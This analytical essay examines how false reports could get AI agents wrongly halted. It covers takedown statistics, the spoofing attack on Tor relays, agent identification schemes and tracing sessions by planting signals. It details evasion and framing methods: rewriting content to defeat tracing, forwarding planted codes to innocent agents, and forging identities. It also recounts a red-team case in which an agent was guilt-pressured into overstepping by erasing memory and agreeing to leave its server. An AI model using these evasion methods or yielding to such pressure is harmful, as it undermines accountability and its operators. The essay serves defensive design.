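Uploaders won about 8.7 million disputes, or 0.35% of all claims. Assuming every successful dispute exposed a wrong claim, the error rate would be 0.35% if everyone with a wrongly claimed video disputed the claim, 3.5% if one in ten did, and 35% if one in a hundred did, and the published figures are consistent with all three rates.

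Many people probably don't dispute false claims. The EFF, a digital rights group, argues that creators are afraid to dispute claims because they could lose their channels. Rights holders also leave over 90% of claimed videos up and take the advertising income, so an uploader who wasn't earning money from a video has little reason to object.

Winning a dispute doesn't prove that the claim was false, because the uploader wins automatically if the claimant doesn't answer within 30 days. Many objections are also weak. In late 2023 YouTube forwarded only 21.4% of the counter-notices it received to claimants, and rejected most of the rest as incomplete or poorly explained. One example it gives of a bad explanation is an uploader who wrote "I gave credit to the copyright owner".

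### Rejected notices at other companies

Automattic, which runs the blogging service WordPress.com, has its staff review takedown notices by hand. Between July and December 2024 it received 2,016 copyright notices. It rejected 75% as incomplete and 8% as abusive, and removed content in response to 16%. The incomplete group includes duplicates, and most of those rejections are not evidence of dishonesty. The abusive group includes false claims of ownership and claims against fair use or material that nobody can copyright.

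A year later, the rejection rate was 86% across 2,431 notices. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) attributes part of the problem to AI-generated mass reporting. One company, Enforcity, sent 838 notices about material that WordPress.com did not host, and kept sending them after Automattic had explained this. Automattic suspects that such firms are paid per notice, valid or not. Enforcity said that technical problems with web addresses caused the rejections and that it was improving its checks.

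Without Enforcity, an automated sender, the number of notices would have fallen by about a fifth from the year before, and Automattic would have rejected about 79% of them, a slightly smaller share than in that year. Enforcity therefore accounts for the whole increase in both notices and rejections. Vendors that publish a rate of false reports about agents should also publish how many senders those reports came from.

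Companies reject takedown notices at very different rates. In 2020 Automattic turned down 83% of notices, Reddit 27%, Google roughly 10%, and Microsoft's Bing less than 0.5%, according to TorrentFreak's *WordPress Rejected 83% of all DMCA Takedown Notices Last Year* (2021). In the first half of 2026 senders asked Bing to remove about 255 million web addresses, and Microsoft accepted 99.71% of them, though it counted only requests that met the formal requirements. Some of this gap must come from differences in who sends the notices, because large search engines deal mainly with professional firms that file in bulk. But a company that barely checks its notices will also reject very few, and an outsider cannot tell it apart from a company whose reporters are honest.

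### Test notices

Researchers have tested takedown channels by sending notices they knew were false, so they did not have to guess how many undisputed notices were valid. The few published tests are old and small, but they are the best evidence of what recipients do when nobody corrects them.

In 2003, researchers at Oxford posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, first published in 1859, on one British and one American website. They then complained to the two hosting providers in the name of an invented John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation. The British provider removed the page within 24 hours. The American provider asked for a declaration of good faith, and the researchers stopped there.

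*The Multatuli Project* (Nas, 2004) describes a larger test by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom. The group opened accounts with ten internet providers and posted an 1871 text by the Dutch author Multatuli, with a note that it was in the public domain. It then sent complaints from a Hotmail address, posing as the legal adviser of a fictional society that claimed to own the copyright. Seven providers removed the text, one of them within three hours. Another of the seven also sent the complainant its customer's address, telephone number and year of birth without being asked.

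Three providers left the text online, but only two had a good reason. UPC doubted that the sender represented the society and asked for proof. XS4ALL looked at the page and had a lawyer explain that the author was long dead. Freeler sent only automatic replies. Two of the providers that gave in, Planet Internet and Demon, had first sent a questionnaire asking for identification and evidence. Bits of Freedom returned it with a made-up address and the telephone number of Rotterdam's city hall, and both providers then told the customer to remove the page within 48 hours. As Google's T-shirt case also showed, a form does little to stop false requests if nobody checks the answers.

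Dara (2011), in *Intermediary Liability in India*, tested seven prominent online companies for the Centre for Internet and Society in Bangalore by sending them takedown notices with obvious legal flaws. New Indian rules required the companies to act on complaints within 36 hours. Dara did not impersonate anyone, and judged that six of the seven complied too readily. One search engine that received a complaint about three gambling-related websites replied that the rules did not apply to it, but removed every page of all three, including a site that only discussed the mathematics of gambling. A news site that was asked to delete one reader comment deleted all fifteen under the article.

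The only company to refuse outright was an online marketplace, which Dara had asked to stop selling a brand of nappies because they could cause a rash. A second news site deleted eight reader comments but defended its own article against the same complaint. Both companies spent legal effort on material that mattered to their business. Quillcart is a small customer of a large vendor, so it is in the same position as the readers whose comments were deleted.

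These tests show that recipients can comply blindly when the law punishes only inaction, but not how many do so today. One of Dara's six may have bought its search results from another of the six, in which case the two removals were one decision. The Dutch group tested only ten providers and did not pick them at random. Even if it had, its result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%. The customers in that test never answered their providers, by design, so a real customer who objected might have done better. The law has also changed. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that hosts need act only on court or government orders, and the EU now has the DSA's rules on notices.

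### AI tools and the growth of complaints

Complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency that forwards consumers' complaints to banks, lenders and credit reporting companies, have had some of the fastest growth. The agency received about 352,400 complaints in 2019, 994,000 in 2021 and 1,657,600 in 2023 (CFPB, 2026). American Banker's *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal citing abuse* (2026) gives totals of 3.2 million for 2024 and 6.6 million for 2025. Complaints about credit reporting account for most of the increase, rising from roughly 150,000 in 2019 to more than five million in 2025.

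The number had nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so AI cannot be the whole explanation, though the steepest growth came afterwards. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the CFPB pointed to several causes in its report on 2025, including AI models and credit repair organisations, which people hire to get bad entries off their credit records.

The CFPB's totals don't show whether the new complaints are false. The agency called its system "overwhelmed by fictitious claims", according to WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026), which also reports a proposal to cut the agency's complaint staff by 40%. An agency that plans to handle fewer complaints has some interest in describing them as fictitious. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) blames the growth on frustration with financial companies that have become less responsive. American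 Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* (2025) cites experts who attribute it to payment scams and publicity about the agency's possible closure, but these explain only a small part of the rise, which consists mostly of credit reporting complaints.

*Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* (Chen, October 2026) reports research by Chris Schmitz that attributed the surge in complaints to ordinary people who could finally manage the paperwork, not to fraud. The article is a secondhand account on a small news site and doesn't include the underlying data. The explanation is plausible for some of the growth, but bulk filing by credit repair firms would produce the same increase. Telling the two apart would require checking a sample of complaints against customers' records.

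Courts provide slightly better evidence, since judges rule on what people file. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examined US federal lawsuits by people without lawyers and found signs of AI drafting in a net 13.9% of complaints written without a standard form after AI tools became available. First-time filers wrote a disproportionate share of these complaints. The complaints cited more law than the others, but judges were more likely to dismiss them, and the people who filed them won no more often. The study shows that AI brings in inexperienced people with weaker cases, but it doesn't show that they are lying, because a dismissed complaint may still describe a real injury.

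Reports from other countries have the same problem. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Iscenko et al., 2026) mentions that cases in German social courts, which hear disputes over welfare benefits, rose by 55% in 2025. Officials at some of the courts attribute the rise largely to AI-generated claims, but this is their impression, not a count of AI-written filings.

Reports can improve even as their number grows. According to *Innovating to address streaming abuse*, by Justin Paine of Cloudflare, copyright reports about sites that Cloudflare hosts rose from about 11,000 in the second half of 2024 to 125,000 in the first half of 2025, and the share that led to action rose from about 9% to 43%. Cloudflare had given several large rights holders a direct reporting connection and told them which reports were usable. Such feedback probably works only on senders who want their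 reports to succeed, since Enforcity also got feedback from Automattic and continued for months. Paine also warns that AI models make it easy to produce large volumes of poor or malicious abuse reports.

### Applying the figures to agents

The difference between open and restricted channels should hold for agents, because it depends on who can submit reports, not on what the reports are about. A vendor that accepts reports only from known security companies would receive far fewer false ones. It would also shut out most people harmed by an agent, such as the gym member who lost a place on a waiting list, because most of them will report an agent only once.

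YouTube's 6% figure should not be applied to AI agents, because it depends on how many honest complaints arrive alongside the false ones. Piracy is so common that YouTube's web form received about 14 justified requests for every abusive one. If a vendor received the same number of abusive reports but a tenth as many justified ones, abusive reports would make up about 42% of the abusive and justified reports combined, compared with 7% on YouTube. Nobody yet has the numbers to show whether harmful agents are rarer than pirated videos.

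The measured rates also include only the false requests that reviewers caught. YouTube can look at the video, and Automattic could see that Enforcity's pages did not exist. A vendor cannot inspect an agent's past visit in the same way, so it would catch a smaller share of false requests and publish a misleadingly low rate.

Disputes, however, should be more informative to a vendor than they are to YouTube. An uploader can ignore a lost advertising payment, but a closed account is too serious for Quillcart to ignore, so it will almost certainly object. Operators of harmful agents will object too, so the vendor would have to look at how disputes end as well as how many there are.

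The compliance rate is the hardest figure to apply to AI agents. The Dutch providers feared liability if they left the text up and lost almost nothing by deleting it, whereas a vendor's main fear is probably bad publicity. Researchers could measure vendors' compliance by filing false reports against an agent whose operator had agreed to the test and counting how many vendors halted it. Dara acknowledged that some institutions might consider such tests unethical. The operator's consent would partly answer that objection, but the test would still deceive the vendor's staff.

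## Finding the exact agent that a report is about

Before weighing a complaint, the recipient has to work out which agent it concerns, which is hard even when everybody is honest. During the Hugging Face intrusion in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face was reconstructing the attack while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its own tests. The attack traffic carried no standard sign of the vendor behind it, and the link between the attack and the test emerged only when the two investigations met. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty to evidence being split between the victim, who sees only what the agent did on its systems, and the vendor, who sees only the account and every call to the model.

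### Names, user-agent strings and network addresses

The retailer's complaint might contain the agent's name, a network address and a user-agent string, which is the text a browser or program sends to a website to identify itself. Nothing checks the user-agent string, so a script on the retailer's own computer can identify itself as Quillcart's agent while it guesses passwords. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) likewise notes that any attacker can mimic the system names that accompany requests to online services.

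Even a genuine name does not identify a single agent. All of Quillcart's instances share one name, and unrelated operators run copies of OpenClaw under the same name. A network address identifies a connection, not the software using it. Agents on rented cloud servers may share an address with other customers' programs, and the address may be reassigned to another customer the following week. The address is also little use to the vendor, which can see Quillcart's servers calling the model but not the shops the agent visits.

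Login details are more specific. But an access token usually identifies a user or device at one service, as Chan and colleagues note, so it cannot be used to track an agent across services. User accounts distinguish between different users' agents, but not between agents of the same user.

A recipient who acts on a name or an address can therefore stop an agent that was not involved, or stop every Quillcart customer's order because one instance went wrong. Hosting companies made both kinds of error in the autumn of 2024.

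### The attack on Tor relays

Tor hides its users' identities by passing their traffic through a chain of relays, which volunteers run, often on rented servers. Only the last relay in a chain, called an exit relay, contacts ordinary websites. Most relays exchange encrypted traffic only with other parts of the network, so they have no reason to contact machines outside it. The attack concentrated on these relays.

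Starting in October 2024, somebody sent connection requests to port 22, the usual entrance for remote logins, on computers around the world. The requests falsely listed the addresses of Tor relays as their source. Faking a source address is easy because the sender fills it in and some networks never check it, although checking has been recommended practice since 1998. On the receiving end, it looked as if a relay was searching for machines to break into.

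Security software at some of the receiving networks automatically emailed complaints to the hosting company that owned each address. The first complaints reached Tor's directory authorities, the servers that maintain the list of relays, on 20 October, according to the Tor Project's *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024). SecurityWeek's *IP Spoofing Attack Tried to Disrupt Tor Network* reports that many came from one company, WatchDogCyberDefense. Little evidence was enough to trigger a complaint. One operator received a complaint about nine connection attempts over two days, and another about three packets.

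The complainants could have detected the forgery. Active Countermeasures' *TOR Network DOS Attack* explains that a computer answers a connection request by replying to the source address. A genuine visitor then confirms the connection, while the owner of a forged address, who requested nothing, sends a reset. Anyone who kept all three messages could tell the two cases apart. But the people who compile lists of hostile addresses often receive only the addresses or the opening requests, and matching up every exchange on a busy connection takes a lot of memory and processing.

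Relay operators found evidence of the forgery on their own side. Bourdon (2024) told the relay operators' mailing list that all four of his relay machines were receiving replies from computers they had never contacted. Another operator blocked all traffic to the complaining company's network on 30 October and still received a complaint about traffic on 3 November. An operator with eleven addresses at the host Hetzner received complaints about only the three that ran relays. A reporter can also make up an attack without forging any packets, and one subscriber asked how many of the complaints were entirely invented. But forged packets gave the attacker honest complainants with real logs, which invented attacks could not.

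The hosts reacted very differently. Vultr closed one operator's four tickets without further action. Hetzner forwarded the complaints, and its legal team told Bourdon that it did not usually act on reports of this kind. Ionos locked the account of an operator called Marie, who lost ten servers at once. Marie thought other factors might have contributed, because the account held about thirteen of Ionos' cheapest servers and may have looked like abuse anyway. One data centre cut off both of a machine's network addresses when only one was in dispute, then unplugged it, and the relay was down for about three days. Some operators shut down their own relays. In *Hetzner abuse complaints on port 22*, on the Tor Project's issue tracker, one describes shutting down several to avoid losing other servers on the same account.

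On 7 November the project announced that helpers had found the source and shut it down. The announcement, in *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22* (gus, 2024), thanks Andrew Morris of the security company GreyNoise and several anonymous contributors, but does not explain how they traced the source or who was responsible. A forged address does not identify the sender, so investigators need other evidence. *Destination-Adjacent Source Address spoofing* (APNIC, 2024) describes one method, used in an unrelated case. Every packet carries a counter that each router along the way reduces by one. By comparing the counters at sensors around the world, researchers could estimate which sensors were nearest to the true source, although their first map was not conclusive.

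The shutdown may not have been complete. Carlo P. (2024) quotes an operator who was still receiving forged packets after the announcement and had traced them as far as one neighbouring network. Another operator, commenting on the Tor forum's copy of *Defending the Tor network*, counted 66 suspicious replies at a relay started after the announcement and none at machines that had never run a relay.

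The Tor Project first described the damage as "a few relays". Gustavo Gus of the Tor Project later put it at between 50 and 150 relays when he spoke to OCCRP, an organisation of investigative journalists. Subscribers to the operators' list counted about 20 lost servers at Ionos alone. Most operators do not seem to be on that list, so the higher estimate is probably more accurate. Tor has thousands of relays, and the project said its users noticed nothing.

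WatchDogCyberDefense later said that it was working on a way to identify forged addresses. The flood of automatic complaints also caused a wider problem. Corallo (2024), replying to Bourdon on a mailing list for network operators, wrote that big hosting companies receive so many worthless complaints that they cannot investigate them. Corallo had started discarding mail from any network that did not answer requests for more information. This works against careless software, but a determined attacker would answer the requests.

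The same trick would not work directly against Quillcart, because an attacker who forges an address never sees the replies and so cannot log in, read a page or place an order. A shop's record of a completed web visit is therefore better evidence of the address than a record of an attempted connection. But the retailer does not need to forge the address if it can rent a server from Quillcart's cloud provider and copy the agent's user-agent string.

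### Instance IDs

Several proposals would give the recipient of a report a better way to identify an agent than its name. Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that each instance carry its own ID, a unique identifier with attached information such as the deployer's name, safety documentation or a record of earlier incidents. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that aircraft's history and information about its type. If an instance starts others, their IDs can be linked to its own, so an investigator could trace a campaign back to the instance that began it.

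To trust such an ID, the receiver must know that nobody altered it in transit, that the claimed author issued it, and that it belongs to the instance presenting it. Encryption in transit and digital signatures can protect against alteration and false authorship. The third condition is harder to verify because an attacker can attach a genuine ID to a different instance. Chan and colleagues suggest borrowing from content provenance standards, which bind a signed claim to a particular piece of content. Even then, the receiver has to trust the author, because a signature can't guarantee that the author is telling the truth.

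If Quillcart's instances carried IDs, the shop whose customer received forty unwanted orders could quote the ID of the instance responsible, and the vendor or Quillcart could stop it. The ID would have to remain available after the instance finished, because complaints arrive later. The paper does not specify how long to keep it. It recommends only limited experiments, mainly where agents handle money or contact real people, with agents that lack IDs still allowed to use services. No general scheme of this kind is in common use, and an operator with something to hide would not take part in one.

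### Signed web requests

Web Bot Auth is further along. An operator publishes a public key on its website, and its agent signs each request with the matching private key. A site can then verify that the request came from someone who holds the operator's key. An impostor who only copies the agent's user-agent string would fail this check. In 2025, the IETF, which writes many internet standards, took up the proposal, Cloudflare began checking the signatures, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began sending them. Signing is voluntary, so a missing signature is not evidence of who sent a request.

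If Quillcart's agent signed every request under this scheme, Quillcart could answer the complaint about the overnight password guessing by pointing out that none of the logged requests carried the agent's signature. The complaint would then fail unless the retailer could suggest why the agent had stopped signing.

A valid signature is weaker evidence against Quillcart than a missing one is in its favour. A valid signature identifies the holder of the key, who is the operator or a company running agents for many operators. It can't be traced to the instance that sent the request unless the operator keeps its own records. A basic signature covers the name of the site and a period of validity, but need not cover the page requested or the data sent. The retailer could take a genuine signed visit to a product page and rewrite the rest of the log entry as an attempt to log in as an administrator,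 and the signature would still be valid. Signing more of each request would prevent this, but it would mean more work for both sides and more signatures that break when an intermediary changes something.

### Agent cards and key-based identities

Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Under the protocol, an agent publishes a card listing its identity, skills, web address and login requirements, which other agents read before they delegate work to it. The agent's publisher writes the card and does not have to sign it. If the card is signed, the signature shows that it is unaltered and comes from the holder of a particular key. All instances behind the same address share one card.

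In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses in version 1.0 of the protocol's specification. They used language models to turn its text into a formal model, searched that model for possible attacks and had experts check the results. Eleven weaknesses remained even if every party followed every rule and turned on every optional protection, including signed cards. One is that nobody verifies the skills listed on a card, so a dishonest agent can advertise abilities it lacks and receive confidential work.

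The most serious weakness for a shutdown request is that each party can identify only the agent that contacts it directly. If Quillcart's agent asks a second company's agent to check prices, and that agent asks a third, the shop at the end sees the third company's agent and cannot verify on whose behalf it is acting. The shop's complaint would then name a contractor. The contractor might blame Quillcart, and the protocol would provide no way to check. Lotfi and colleagues analysed the specification and did not attack working systems, so some companies may have closed these gaps themselves. The researchers reported this weakness to the protocol's technical committee, which is working on it with them.

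Key-based identities remove the need for a central registrar. An agent's operator generates a pair of keys and derives a permanent identifier from the public one. Anyone can then check that messages signed under this identifier come from the same key holder. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an adversary can register valid identifiers at negligible cost. The rival retailer could create a thousand of them and mount a Sybil attack on any reporting channel that treated each as an independent witness. An operator can also replace the model behind a key while the identifier stays the same. A related industry standard, SPIFFE, certifies which server or software container is running, but not which model it runs or how it behaves.

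Ramil and colleagues propose adding a fingerprint of the model, measurements of its behaviour over time, and a time-limited signed link from the agent to a responsible human. The signed link would help a recipient most, because it would identify somebody to contact. The fingerprint would be difficult for Quillcart, which calls a model on the vendor's computers and cannot inspect the model's files. The scheme is a formal design with proofs that depend on stated assumptions, and nobody has shown that it works at scale.

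False reporters can use all of these identifiers too. A shop can copy any ID that Quillcart's agent shows it into an invented complaint. The vendor would find the right instance at once, and the precision would make the complaint more convincing.

### Tracing a session through the vendor's logs

Chocron and colleagues use another method that needs no identifier and no cooperation from the agent. An authorised party plants distinctive content where the agent will read it. The agent passes what it reads to its model, so the content ends up in the vendor's logs, next to the account that paid for the call. The vendor can then find the account by searching its logs for the content.

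Their protocol starts when a victim reports an incident to an authority, such as the police, a platform's abuse team or an infrastructure company. The authority draws up a list of possible signals suited to the situation, secretly picks some at random and works them into content for the agent. If the agent answers messages or phone calls, the authority can contact it directly. If the agent chooses its own targets, the authority has to guess where it will go next and leave the content there, with a trigger that records when something reads it. If the authority guesses wrong, the agent never reads the signals and the search finds nothing.

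The authority then sends the signals and a short time window to each participating vendor. The vendor searches the sessions (continuous runs of an agent) that were active in that window and lists every one that contains at least m of the k planted signals, with the best matches first. The vendor runs the search itself, so the authority does not see unrelated customers' conversations. The vendor can warn, slow or suspend the account it finds, or give the result to the authority. A session is narrower than an account, so the match can lead to the single Quillcart instance that placed the forty orders.

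The simplest signal is a unique piece of text, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a support message. The vendor needs only one such code, which it can find with an ordinary text search. In the tests, this search recovered every code planted in conversations and in the pages of hacking exercises. The method can fail if an agent strips out hidden text or summarises the page before passing it to the model. Codes in visible text and file names survived better than codes in hidden fields.

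A criminal who knows about the method can destroy the code by rewriting everything the agent reads. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested signals of meaning and style, such as a caller's mood or the layout and purpose of a page. Rewording alone does not remove these signals, and removing them can deprive the agent of information it needs. Any one of them appears in many innocent sessions, so the vendor has to look for a combination.

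The tests used about 180,000 unmarked conversations written by a language model, about 200,000 unmarked web pages, and 150 unmarked sessions of an agent attacking practice websites. Software checked each session for the planted signals. The table gives results for five signals.

| Setting | Signals required | Marked sessions found | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
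|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewriting, the adversary knows the full list of possible signals and rewrites every one it finds. This worked well on short conversations, where each signal appears in few places, but badly on web pages, which repeat their purpose in headings, menus and text. An adversary who also knows k and m can discard any input with too many candidate signals. Under the stricter settings the paper tested, it would have had to discard 84% of ordinary conversations and 46% of ordinary pages to be safe. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, and the experiments did not correct for length, so the detection rates in those two settings may be too high.

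The method works best on operators who do nothing to avoid it. This makes legitimate targets of false reports, such as Quillcart, easy to find, because they have no reason to disguise what their agents read. A careful criminal can cut the detection rate in conversations to about a fifth, or avoid the protocol entirely by running an open model on their own machines.

### How many innocent sessions match by chance

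Suppose 200,000 sessions were active in the time window, each planted signal occurs by chance in 10% of them, the signals are independent, and a match requires all k signals. The chance that an innocent session matches is then 0.1^k, and the expected number of false matches is 200,000 × 0.1^k.

| Signals planted, all required | Chance for one innocent session | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
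| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 200 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0002 |

With nine signals, a vendor could run 5,000 such searches and expect one false match, provided that all nine must match. With five signals, the vendor should expect 2 false matches per search if all five must match. Accepting any four of the five, to allow for signals that get lost on the way, raises that number to 92.

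The assumption of independence matters even more. In the web test with all five signals required, 2.0% of unmarked pages matched. Among 200,000 sessions that would be 4,000 false matches instead of 2. Independent signals would produce that rate only if each occurred in about 46% of pages. The hacking exercises allow a more direct check. The software found an average of 6.3 of the 28 possible signals in an unmarked session, or about 22%. If the signals were independent, all seven signals in a randomly chosen set would appear in roughly 0.003% of sessions. The measured rate was 1.8%, about 600 times as high. This figure is rough because there were only 150 sessions, but independent signals would produce practically no matches in a group that small.

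Signals occur together because pages of the same type resemble each other. The practice sessions all came from the same fifteen challenges, and agents that visit online shops would also meet the same layouts and sales talk. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that the frequency of each signal does not show how often signals occur together. They measure false matches rather than give a general guarantee about them.

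The stricter settings help, but they do not narrow the search to one session. With nine signals planted in a conversation and six required, the vendor found 79% of marked sessions and wrongly matched 0.20% of the others. In a window with 200,000 active sessions, that means about 400 innocent sessions on the list and a one-in-five chance that the right one is missing. A window with 1,000 sessions would produce about two innocent matches. Knowing exactly when the agent read the content therefore helps as much as adding signals. Staff can read two or three sessions, whereas a vendor that suspended everyone on a list of 400 would repeat the error of the hosts in the Tor case.

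A unique code avoids nearly all of this, because a long random string practically never occurs twice by accident. For an honest operator's agent, the main question is then what a match means.

### Framing an agent with a genuine match

A match shows that a session read the planted content, but not that the session caused the harm. To link the two, the protocol relies on the authority's claim that the agent that read the content also caused the incident. The vendor cannot check this claim by searching for the content again.

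The retailer could exploit this if it could make requests itself or had a friend who could. Quillcart's agent visits the retailer's product pages every morning to compare prices. The retailer puts a unique code on one of those pages and waits for the visit. It then falsely reports a night of password guessing and asks the vendor which agent read the code. The vendor finds Quillcart's session and account. Because the agent really did read the code, the vendor's own logs seem to confirm the accusation. Unlike in the attack on Tor, nobody has forged an address or pretended to be Quillcart.

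Chocron and colleagues include several rules against misuse. Only authorised parties may make requests, and the vendor authenticates them, requires a legitimate basis, limits how many requests they can send and keeps a record for audit. Staff should review a match through the vendor's abuse or legal process before acting on it, and choose a threshold that suits the consequences of a mistake.

Excluding the general public is the most useful of these measures, because the retailer could not send the request under its own name. Verifying that a requester is genuine is a separate problem. Rate limits would stop somebody from searching through a vendor's customers with repeated requests, but framing an agent takes only one. An audit can reveal a requester whose accusations keep failing, which discourages a police force or platform with a reputation to lose, but it comes too late for the first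 victim. Raising the threshold does not help, because a framed session contains every planted signal.

An honest authority does not fully solve the problem either. Suppose the retailer reports the invented attack to a real police unit, which supplies a code and asks the retailer to show it to the attacker. Only the retailer knows which visitor sees the code, so it can show it to Quillcart's agent and report that the attacker picked it up. The authority's credentials, request and audit trail would all be in order.

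A real attacker could also pass the signals on to an innocent agent. If the attacker's agent reads a page with a code in it, the attacker can remove the code from that agent's input and send it to somebody else's customer service agent within seconds. The innocent agent's session then contains the code, inside the time window. Chocron and colleagues assume that an adversary cannot force an honest vendor to return a false match, but here the vendor would correctly report that the session contained the code. Signals of style and layout are harder to pass on, since the attacker would have to forward most of the content.

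The vendor's logs could expose a framing because they contain the model's outputs as well as its inputs. An agent usually requests each action through the model's output, so a session that guessed passwords should contain requests to submit them. If the session that read the code contains only price comparisons, the accusation is probably false or concerns another agent. If it does contain the login attempts, their times should match the victim's records. The paper requires review before action but does not describe this kind of comparison, which would be the most valuable addition. The comparison would miss any actions that the operator's software takes without calling the model, because the vendor never sees them.

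The authority can also strengthen the link by planting a code in the reply to a failed login. Finding that code in an agent's sessions would show that the agent received the reply to an attempted login, whereas a code on a public page would show only that it visited the page. This works only if the authority controls the server and does not rely on the complainant to send the code. The authority could serve a second code to ordinary visitors at the same time. If both codes turned up in Quillcart's sessions, the investigators would know that its agent was also visiting as an ordinary customer, and they would need to check where each code came from.

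The vendor keeps each request confidential from the operator, which is sensible when the operator may be a criminal who would move to another account. But this makes errors harder to correct, because Quillcart cannot explain before the vendor decides that its agent reads that page every morning. Chocron and colleagues tested the method on their own data, not on any vendor's logs, so there is no record yet of how often real requests lead to the wrong account.

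## Checking who is asking and what right they have

Once the vendor has found the right Quillcart account, it still has to assess the person who complained and their claims. The reporter may not be who they claim to be (identity), may have no right to make this request about this agent (standing), or may be wrong or lying about what happened (truth). A report can pass any one of these checks and fail the others, as four imaginary reports to Quillcart's vendor show.

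| Report | Identity | Standing | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer, under its own name, sends doctored logs of password guessing on its site | Genuine | Yes, as owner of the site | False |
| The retailer poses as a small shop that really did receive forty unwanted orders | False | None | True |
| A former Quillcart employee asks the vendor to cancel the agent's access keys | Genuine | None since leaving | No claim to check |
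| A customer using a nickname complains that the agent bought forty kettles on their card | Unknown | Yes | True |

The most awkward of these cases is an impostor whose report is true. If the vendor spots the impersonation and discards the report, nobody looks into the forty orders. If the vendor confirms the report and then trusts the impostor, it may also close the whole account as requested. The vendor should investigate the orders and ignore the request to close the account.

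US copyright law already treats a sender's authority to request a takedown differently from the accuracy of the request. Senders must state under penalty of perjury that they are authorized to act for the copyright owner, but an honest mistake about the infringement is not perjury. The threat of perjury also does little to deter senders who can't be identified, such as the T-shirt sellers who used false names.

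Standing also depends on what the reporter asks for. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week exercise in which twenty researchers tried to break OpenClaw agents that had email accounts, a chat server and control over their own files. One agent, Ash, had published a document naming six researchers without their consent. When one of them complained, Ash offered to remove his name, which would have settled a genuine grievance. But he was testing how far guilt would push the agent, so he rejected the offer and kept asking for more. Ash erased all the researchers' names from its memory files, agreed to leave the server and told other users that it was done responding. After more than an hour, the owner stepped in and overruled the agreement.

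The researcher was entitled to have his name taken down, but not to decide whether the agent could serve anyone else. Likewise, the customer with the forty kettles can demand a refund and an end to their own orders, but being a victim doesn't automatically give them the right to stop the agent for every other customer.

### Revoking access tokens

Computer systems have long handled requests to cancel passwords, tokens and certificates, and their designers had to decide who may make those requests. OAuth, for example, lets a user give an app limited access to an account at another service without sharing the password. The service issues the app a token, a string of characters that the app sends with each request. Quillcart's agent might hold a token for a customer's email account so that it can read delivery notices.

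*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out the procedure for cancelling a token. The app sends the token along with its own credentials. The server checks the credentials, then checks that it issued this token to this app, and refuses the request if either check fails. Otherwise it cancels the token immediately and may cancel related ones too. The app gives no reason for the request, so the server has none to verify. It uses its own records to establish which app is asking and whether that app has the right to cancel the token.

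Some apps, such as phone apps, cannot store a secret securely and identify themselves only by a public ID. Anyone who obtains one of their tokens can therefore cancel it. Lodderstedt and colleagues accept this because a thief could do much more damage by using the token, and after a cancellation the user only has to grant permission again.

The same reasoning supports letting Quillcart stop its agent with the main key to its vendor account. Somebody who stole that key could already run up enormous bills, so the power to stop the agent adds little to the danger. The reasoning does not support a key that can only stop the agent, which Quillcart might reasonably give to a night-shift employee. A thief could use that key only to stop the agent, but that is exactly what the rival retailer wants. Having to log in again is also a much smaller nuisance than having the agent stopped in the middle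 of a task.

Token revocation becomes riskier when outsiders can request it. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) is a draft standard that would let a company's login provider or security software tell a service to cancel all of a user's tokens, for example when an employee leaves. Such drafts last at most six months, and this one was due to expire on 29 August 2026. Parecki warns that the feature creates a new way to lock people out. Every request must therefore carry proof of who sent it, the sender's credential should allow only revocation, and each login provider should be able to act only on its own customers' users. The draft recommends a signed message that works once, at one address, and suggests that it expire after five minutes.

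A vendor could copy most of this for a few trusted outsiders. A bank might receive a credential that stops only the instances using its customers' cards. Anyone who stole the credential could interrupt some of Quillcart's orders but not close its account, and a sudden run of stops would show up in the vendor's logs.

### Revoking website certificates

Browsers use a website's certificate to confirm that a public key belongs to that site. A company called a certificate authority issues the certificate, and the site keeps the matching private key secret. If the private key leaks, an impostor can pose as the site, so the authority has to revoke the certificate. A wrongful revocation can make browsers reject a safe site, much as a wrongful halt stops a legitimate agent.

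Many authorities use an automated protocol set out in *Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME)* (Barnes et al., 2019). Before revoking a certificate, the server must verify that an authorised key signed the request. It has to accept three signers:

- the account that obtained the certificate
- an account that has proved control of every domain name in the certificate
- anyone who holds the certificate's own private key

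Someone who buys a domain name can use their control of it to cancel a certificate the seller still holds, without the seller's help. But one certificate can cover several sites, and control of one site is not enough to cancel it, because that would take down the others too. A vendor could likewise refuse to stop a shared service when only one of its customers asks.

The private-key rule lets strangers request revocation. A security researcher who finds a leaked key online can sign a request with it, and the signature proves that the key has leaked. The authority doesn't need to know the researcher's name or connection to the site. Similarly, if someone finds Quillcart's vendor key in a public code library and sends it to the vendor, the vendor can look it up and cancel it without asking who found it, whereas a complaint about the agent's behaviour doesn't come with its own proof.

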